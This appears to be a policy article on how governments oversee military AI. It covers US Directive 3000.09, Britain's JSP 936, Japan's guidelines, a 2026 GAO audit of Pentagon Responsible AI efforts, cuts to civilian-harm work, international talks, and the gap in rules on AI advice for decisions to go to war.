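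In December 2025 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, made 13 recommendations after finding that Pentagon policies for testing weapons did not fully follow good practice, such as involving testers early and testing in repeated rounds (*Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities*, 2025). Both practices matter especially for AI, because developers may update a model many times after the first test. Earlier that year, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had ordered the Pentagon's independent office for operational testing to cut its staff by about half.

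### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The best-known national rule on autonomous weapons is US Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires human judgement over the use of force, and it requires each weapon to be tested in realistic conditions against an adversary who adapts.

Most autonomous weapons also need senior approval twice. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve a weapon before formal development begins. A second approval is required before units receive it, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the under secretary for research and engineering. Some weapons are exempt, including supervised defences that protect ships and bases from sudden missile attacks. The deputy secretary can waive the senior review if the military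 need is urgent.

Congress has begun to monitor these waivers. The defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, which it passed in December 2025, requires the Pentagon to tell the defence committees which weapons have waivers, why, and for how long. Toh (2025), in *The Good, Bad and Really Weird AI Provisions*, calls this a small but critical step, though the act doesn't limit the waivers. The reports go to the committees, so the public may learn little from them.

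In the border war, a drone that searched for launchers and attacked them without human confirmation would need both approvals, but a guided missile fired at a truck that an officer had chosen would need neither. The directive doesn't cover the software that put that truck at the top of a list of several hundred, or the chatbot that wrote the minister's summary, because neither is a weapon. Yet a fault in the ranking software could affect every strike of the campaign, far more than a fault in one drone would.

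Having a person approve each target on the list, the usual defence of this arrangement, helps only to the extent that it gives that person real control. The time senior officials would need is also a reason not to extend the directive to everything. The Pentagon has counted 378 uses of AI, and if each review took each senior official two hours, reviewing them all would take each official about 19 working weeks. It would be more sensible to extend senior review only to software that nominates targets or informs a decision to use force.

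### British and Japanese rules

In Britain, Joint Service Publication 936 (JSP 936), which the Ministry of Defence issued in November 2024, applies to AI throughout the ministry, from weapons to office software. Each of the ministry's main organisations has a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who is accountable for how it follows the rules. Project teams must assess ethical and technical risks throughout a system's life and refer the more serious ones to more senior people.

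The UK Ministry of Defence's Responsible AI Senior Officers summarised their work on governance, risk management, training and accountability in *Laying the Groundwork Responsible AI Senior Officers Report 2025* (2025). As the title suggests, the arrangements are new. The officers help to run the programme they describe, so an outside audit would be better evidence of whether it works.

Japan's defence ministry chose a narrower approach. Its June 2025 guidelines apply to the research and development of equipment that uses AI. Officials first classify a project as high or low risk, depending mainly on how much the AI influences the equipment's destructive power. High-risk projects then go through a legal and policy review, which rules out weapons that would break international law or operate without human involvement. A technical review follows.

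The Japanese rules would subject the launcher-hunting drone to close scrutiny but would not cover a chatbot that summarises reports for ministers. JSP 936 would cover both if the Ministry of Defence ran them. However, British ministers deciding on war also take advice from the Cabinet Office, the Foreign Office and the intelligence agencies, and the ministry's internal rules don't bind them. Whether JSP 936 applies to an AI-written summary could therefore depend on which department produced it.

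### The audit of October 2026

The Pentagon's closest equivalent to JSP 936 is a set of policies it calls Responsible AI. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (14 October 2026) traces them from ethical principles adopted in 2020, through a 2021 memo with six "tenets", to a 2022 plan with 64 lines of effort. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) provides the guidance, and the services and agencies apply it. The tenets include governance, testing and the workforce, but they are not binding in the way a formal instruction is. "It's a memo, right, at the end of the day," said Alissa Czyz, who directed the audit, in KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, a story from NPR.

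GAO found that 29 of the 64 efforts were incomplete in April 2026, four years into the plan. In February, the CDAO's Responsible AI Division had filled only three of its ten authorised posts, as *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) also reported. Officials told GAO they were unlikely to fill the rest while the office was being reorganised.

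The count of 29 is a rough measure because it counts naming a responsible official, one of the first efforts the components completed, the same as building a testing tool. The staffing figure is easier to interpret. Three people for 378 uses of AI is 126 uses each. In a working year of 220 days, each person would have less than two days for each use. With a full team of ten, each would have nearly six. The division doesn't have to approve every project, since the services do most of the work, but it is supposed to help them. Officials also believe the true number of uses is higher than 378.

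A council meant to help the services learn from each other also did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025. CDAO officials blamed competing work, including a toolkit for generative AI. Officials in four parts of the department said collaboration could have eased problems they had during the gap. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a blog post that quotes the audit at length, cites the Air Force, which struggled to learn from others while setting up its own oversight. The council has resumed, but it still has no charter defining roles or how often it meets, so it could lapse again.

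GAO also surveyed ten parts of the department, including the armed services, two intelligence agencies and Cyber Command, and asked each about one AI project.

| Finding | Out of ten |
|---|---|
| Component had set up an oversight body in its guidance, or begun to | 9 |
| Component had taken steps to set up oversight activities | 7 |
| Respondents expected continuous monitoring after fielding | 7 |
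| Respondents didn't know whether there would be such monitoring | 3 |
| Respondents had identified risks in operational use | 6 |
| Respondents said no project requirements matched the tenets | 4 |

The three who didn't know about monitoring are the most worrying, because software that passed its tests may fail when an enemy changes how it operates. The six who had identified risks may be a good sign, since a team that has found none may not have looked for any.

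These numbers can't be projected onto the other projects, as GAO cautions. Even if the ten had been chosen at random, three out of ten would be consistent with a true share of anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent. The survey ran from 12 June to 14 August 2025, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). The council was dormant for most or all of that time, and the Pentagon's new AI strategy was still months away, so the answers may describe a period when oversight was unusually weak, or one when it was stronger than it later became.

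Most of the projects that GAO and NPR describe support military operations, for example by recognising targets, processing surveillance or improving tactical decisions. The survey provides little evidence about oversight of tactical AI and even less about AI advice to the president.

Bot Mutiny reports two comments from the survey that are also relevant to strategic uses. The Marine Corps said it could not get Responsible AI tools on classified networks, where most advice on war would circulate. The Air Force said suppliers' models lacked transparency about their data, algorithms or characteristics.

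The Pentagon agreed to write a charter for the council and address the staff shortage. It had done neither by 22 October, but that was only eight days after the audit appeared. Its slow response to older audits is better evidence of whether oversight works. An earlier review, the DoD inspector general's *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office's...* (2025), found the CDAO overdue with basic AI policy. The inspector general said the delay had left the office's role unclear and caused confusion with the chief information officer. GAO had also asked the department for a timeline for identifying who belongs to its AI workforce, but received no new information between August 2024 and September 2025. ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing* reports that GAO now wants Congress to consider ordering the Pentagon to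 act on this request and on an earlier recommendation about collaboration.

The department also doesn't require officials to record what they learn from buying AI. GAO asked it to add this requirement in *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026). Without such records, one service can repeat another's mistake with the same supplier.

The CDAO is not very independent either. Its job is both to spread AI through the department and to oversee its responsible use. Until August 2025 it reported to the deputy secretary. It now reports to Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations with Anthropic and wants the department to adopt AI faster.

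### Cuts to civilian-harm work

A department can also weaken oversight by removing the people who investigate the results. In 2022 the Pentagon adopted a plan to track, investigate and reduce civilian harm, and Congress required the department by law to keep a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence. In May 2026 the inspector general reported that, besides the loss of staff and funding mentioned earlier, meetings had stopped, although nobody had formally decided the programme's future. A year earlier, the department had asked Congress to repeal the law requiring the centre.

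The Pentagon's inspector general warned that the department "may not comply" with its own policy on civilian harm, which federal law requires, according to Military Times' *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program* (2026). Army Secretary Dan Driscoll told Congress that the Pentagon remained committed to reducing civilian harm and attributed some of the disruption to reorganisation. Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, went further than the inspector general and told Driscoll that the department was already breaking the law. By the end of 2025, the department had fully met none of the main objectives of its plan to reduce civilian harm, according to Al Jazeera's account of the inspector general's findings.

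Truthout's *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI*, which summarises reporting by The Intercept, reports that the centre shrank from 40 people to nine during 2025 and that Centcom's civilian-harm team went from ten to one. Truthout is an advocacy outlet, but the direction of the change matches the inspector general's findings.

It also reports that staff now use AI, including the Maven Smart System, to assess the civilian surroundings of a target. If staff use the same system to help nominate a building and then check who is near it, a mistaken record can cause errors in both steps. A specialist with separate sources might have noticed the playground at Minab.

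The Pentagon counted 153 civilians killed by U.S. military operations in 2025, excluding people killed in strikes on boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific (CBS News, *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says*, 2026). The strike on the school in Minab killed about as many people in one morning. With so few investigators, the count for 2026 may be less reliable than earlier ones, and a fall in recorded deaths would not necessarily mean that fewer civilians had died.

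### What review costs in speed and lives

In a January 2026 speech at SpaceX, Hegseth complained of committee approvals that take months or years, and said that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment." His AI strategy that month called for an "AI-first" force and redefined Responsible AI to mean using models without suppliers' limits on lawful military uses, the issue behind the dispute with Anthropic.

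There is a good argument behind Hegseth's complaint. Suppose new software for shooting down drones would save two soldiers a week. Delaying it for a 26-week review would lead to 52 deaths. If there is a one in ten chance that the software has a fault that would kill 100 people, and the review is certain to find it, the review saves ten lives on average, so it would be better to skip it. But if a well-staffed team could do the same review in four weeks, the delay would lead to eight deaths and the review would be worth doing. The best answer is often a bigger review team, so it is odd that the department has left seven of ten posts empty.

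The Pentagon used to make a similar point. Its 2022 plan presented Responsible AI as a way to speed adoption, because soldiers hesitate to use software they don't trust. Commanders also seem to see value in some oversight. When Hegseth polled top commanders in 2025 about cutting the civilian-harm programme, all of them advised keeping it (Rose and Allam, 2026, *Top Commanders Told Hegseth Not to Cut Civilian Protection Program, Poll Showed*). By August 2026 the department was considering restoring part of it.

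The case for deploying AI quickly is much weaker for strategic uses. If a tool that summarises intelligence for ministers were delayed six months for review, staff would lose some working hours, while a hidden fault in it might contribute to a war. Early warning is the main exception, because without it people may die in an attack the government could have foreseen.

On 30 September 2026, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, a headquarters under a four-star officer that would bring together the military's scattered drone programmes. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that a memo of 30 November sets a target of 1 October 2027 for the command to begin work. A new command of this kind needs a law from Congress, but according to the memo, if Congress doesn't pass one, the secretary "can delegate available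 authorities as necessary." Doing so would weaken one of legislators' few chances to set conditions, such as minimum testing, before the money and staff are in place. Directive 3000.09 would still apply to the command's weapons, and Congress would at least hear of any waivers.

### The double black box

In *The Double Black Box* (2025), the law professor Ashley Deeks describes a problem for all these overseers. National security agencies are already a black box to the public because they work in secret. AI adds a second black box inside the first, because even the officials who use a system may not know how it reached its answer. Deeks worries that this makes it harder to tell whether officials obey the law, act competently and can give reasons for what they do.

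A legislator with a security clearance can see classified information about a military AI system but may lack the skills to understand how the model reaches its decisions. The company that built the model has the skills but, as the Anthropic case showed, can't see what the Pentagon's staff ask it. Few people outside the department are likely to have both the access and the expertise.

Secrecy hides less about military operations than about strategic decisions, because strikes leave evidence that a government doesn't control. At Minab there were survivors, wreckage and satellite images, and a UN mission reached its findings although the Pentagon had published none. An error in a minister's brief leaves no such evidence, and if ministers decide against war, the public may never learn that the brief existed. The opacity of AI systems also matters more in strategic decisions, because governments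 have too few past cases to check a forecast against and can examine little besides the reasoning behind it.

AI could make it harder for parliaments to see what defence agencies are doing. ChatAI's *The Pentagon Turns to AI to Draft Congressional Reports* says Michael has claimed that AI could draft a report to Congress in five hours instead of 200. Faster drafting would be welcome, as agencies often submit these reports late. But if the model leaves out an awkward finding, the committee won't know it is missing, just as a minister wouldn't know about a missing warning.

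Deeks has suggested treating the riskiest uses of AI in national security like covert action. In the United States, the president must approve a covert action in writing and notify the intelligence committees of Congress. The same rule for AI would create a record and make one person answerable. The committees would still struggle to understand how an AI system reached its results, so they would need technical staff with clearances. Members who learned of a problem could not discuss it publicly.

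Congress has taken a more modest step for the agencies that advise on war. Toh reports that the fiscal 2026 act directs the heads of intelligence agencies to track how well their AI performs, including whether it is accurate, lawful and fair, and calls for testing standards for publicly available models. He considers this framework "threadbare" compared with the Biden administration's guidance, whose status is uncertain. The framework's general terms could lead to box-ticking. For example, an agency might report that a model is "effective" because analysts like it, without comparing the model's summaries with the original material.

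### What international talks cover

National rules stop at the border, so states have tried to agree on common ones in three main settings.

| Setting | Scope | Force | Covers advice on going to war? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN weapons talks in Geneva | Lethal autonomous weapons | Could lead to a binding treaty | No |
| REAIM summits | All military AI | Voluntary | In general terms |
| UN General Assembly resolutions | Separate ones on autonomous weapons and on all military AI | Not binding | In general terms |

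The weapons talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. In 2023 its members asked a group of government experts to draft elements of a possible agreement on autonomous weapons. The group was to report to the treaty's review conference, scheduled for 16 to 20 November 2026. Its drafts would ban autonomous weapons that can't comply with humanitarian law and regulate the others. The talks require consensus, so a single state can block an agreement.

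Like Directive 3000.09, the drafts deal with weapons that select and engage targets. A treaty on those terms could ban the launcher-hunting drone without restricting the list of targets. The narrow scope is partly deliberate, since it gives negotiators a better chance of agreeing, and the treaty was never meant to regulate how governments take advice.

The REAIM (Responsible AI in the Military Domain) process has a much wider scope. It began with a summit in The Hague in 2023. About 60 states endorsed a "blueprint for action" in Seoul in 2024, but China did not. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 states attending signed the declaration, and neither the United States nor China did. Although its commitments are voluntary, the process has lost support from the states whose conduct matters most.

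The UN General Assembly's 2024 resolution on military AI (79/239) affirms that international law applies to AI throughout its life cycle. It also mentions the risk that AI could lead to miscalculation and lower the threshold for conflict. States held follow-up talks in Geneva in June 2026. Campaigners and cautious ministries can cite the resolution, but it doesn't specify what a cabinet should check before relying on a forecast.

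### Are decisions to go to war a blind spot?

Erskine and Miller argue that governments and researchers concentrate on how AI is used to fight wars and overlook its part in decisions to start them. The rules described above largely support this argument. Directive 3000.09 and the Geneva drafts cover weapons, and the Japanese guidelines cover equipment. GAO's survey mainly covered operational projects. REAIM and the General Assembly mention the wider dangers but don't set a procedure for addressing them.

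Some existing rules partly cover strategic decisions. JSP 936 applies to any AI advice that Britain's defence ministry produces, and the American act covers the intelligence agencies. Several governments have also promised to keep people in control of the use of nuclear weapons, and the UN Charter's limits on force apply whatever software a government has consulted. But there is no rule for how leaders use all this material together in a cabinet room or the White House, and no body with the right to check whether they complied.

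The gap in the rules on AI in decisions on war is a real blind spot, but it calls for a short rule at this stage. A secret practice could grow for years before the public saw any evidence of it, and a government will accept limits more easily before its staff depend on the tools. A sceptic could reply that the gap may do little harm, because there is no public evidence that AI has changed a decision on war. Detailed regulation of a practice that hardly exists would also involve a lot of guesswork. Under a short rule, a government could let one auditor with full clearance pick ten past briefs on the use of force each year, find out which contained AI output, and compare that output with the original reports. The auditor could then tell parliament how many contained errors or omissions, without revealing what the briefs said.
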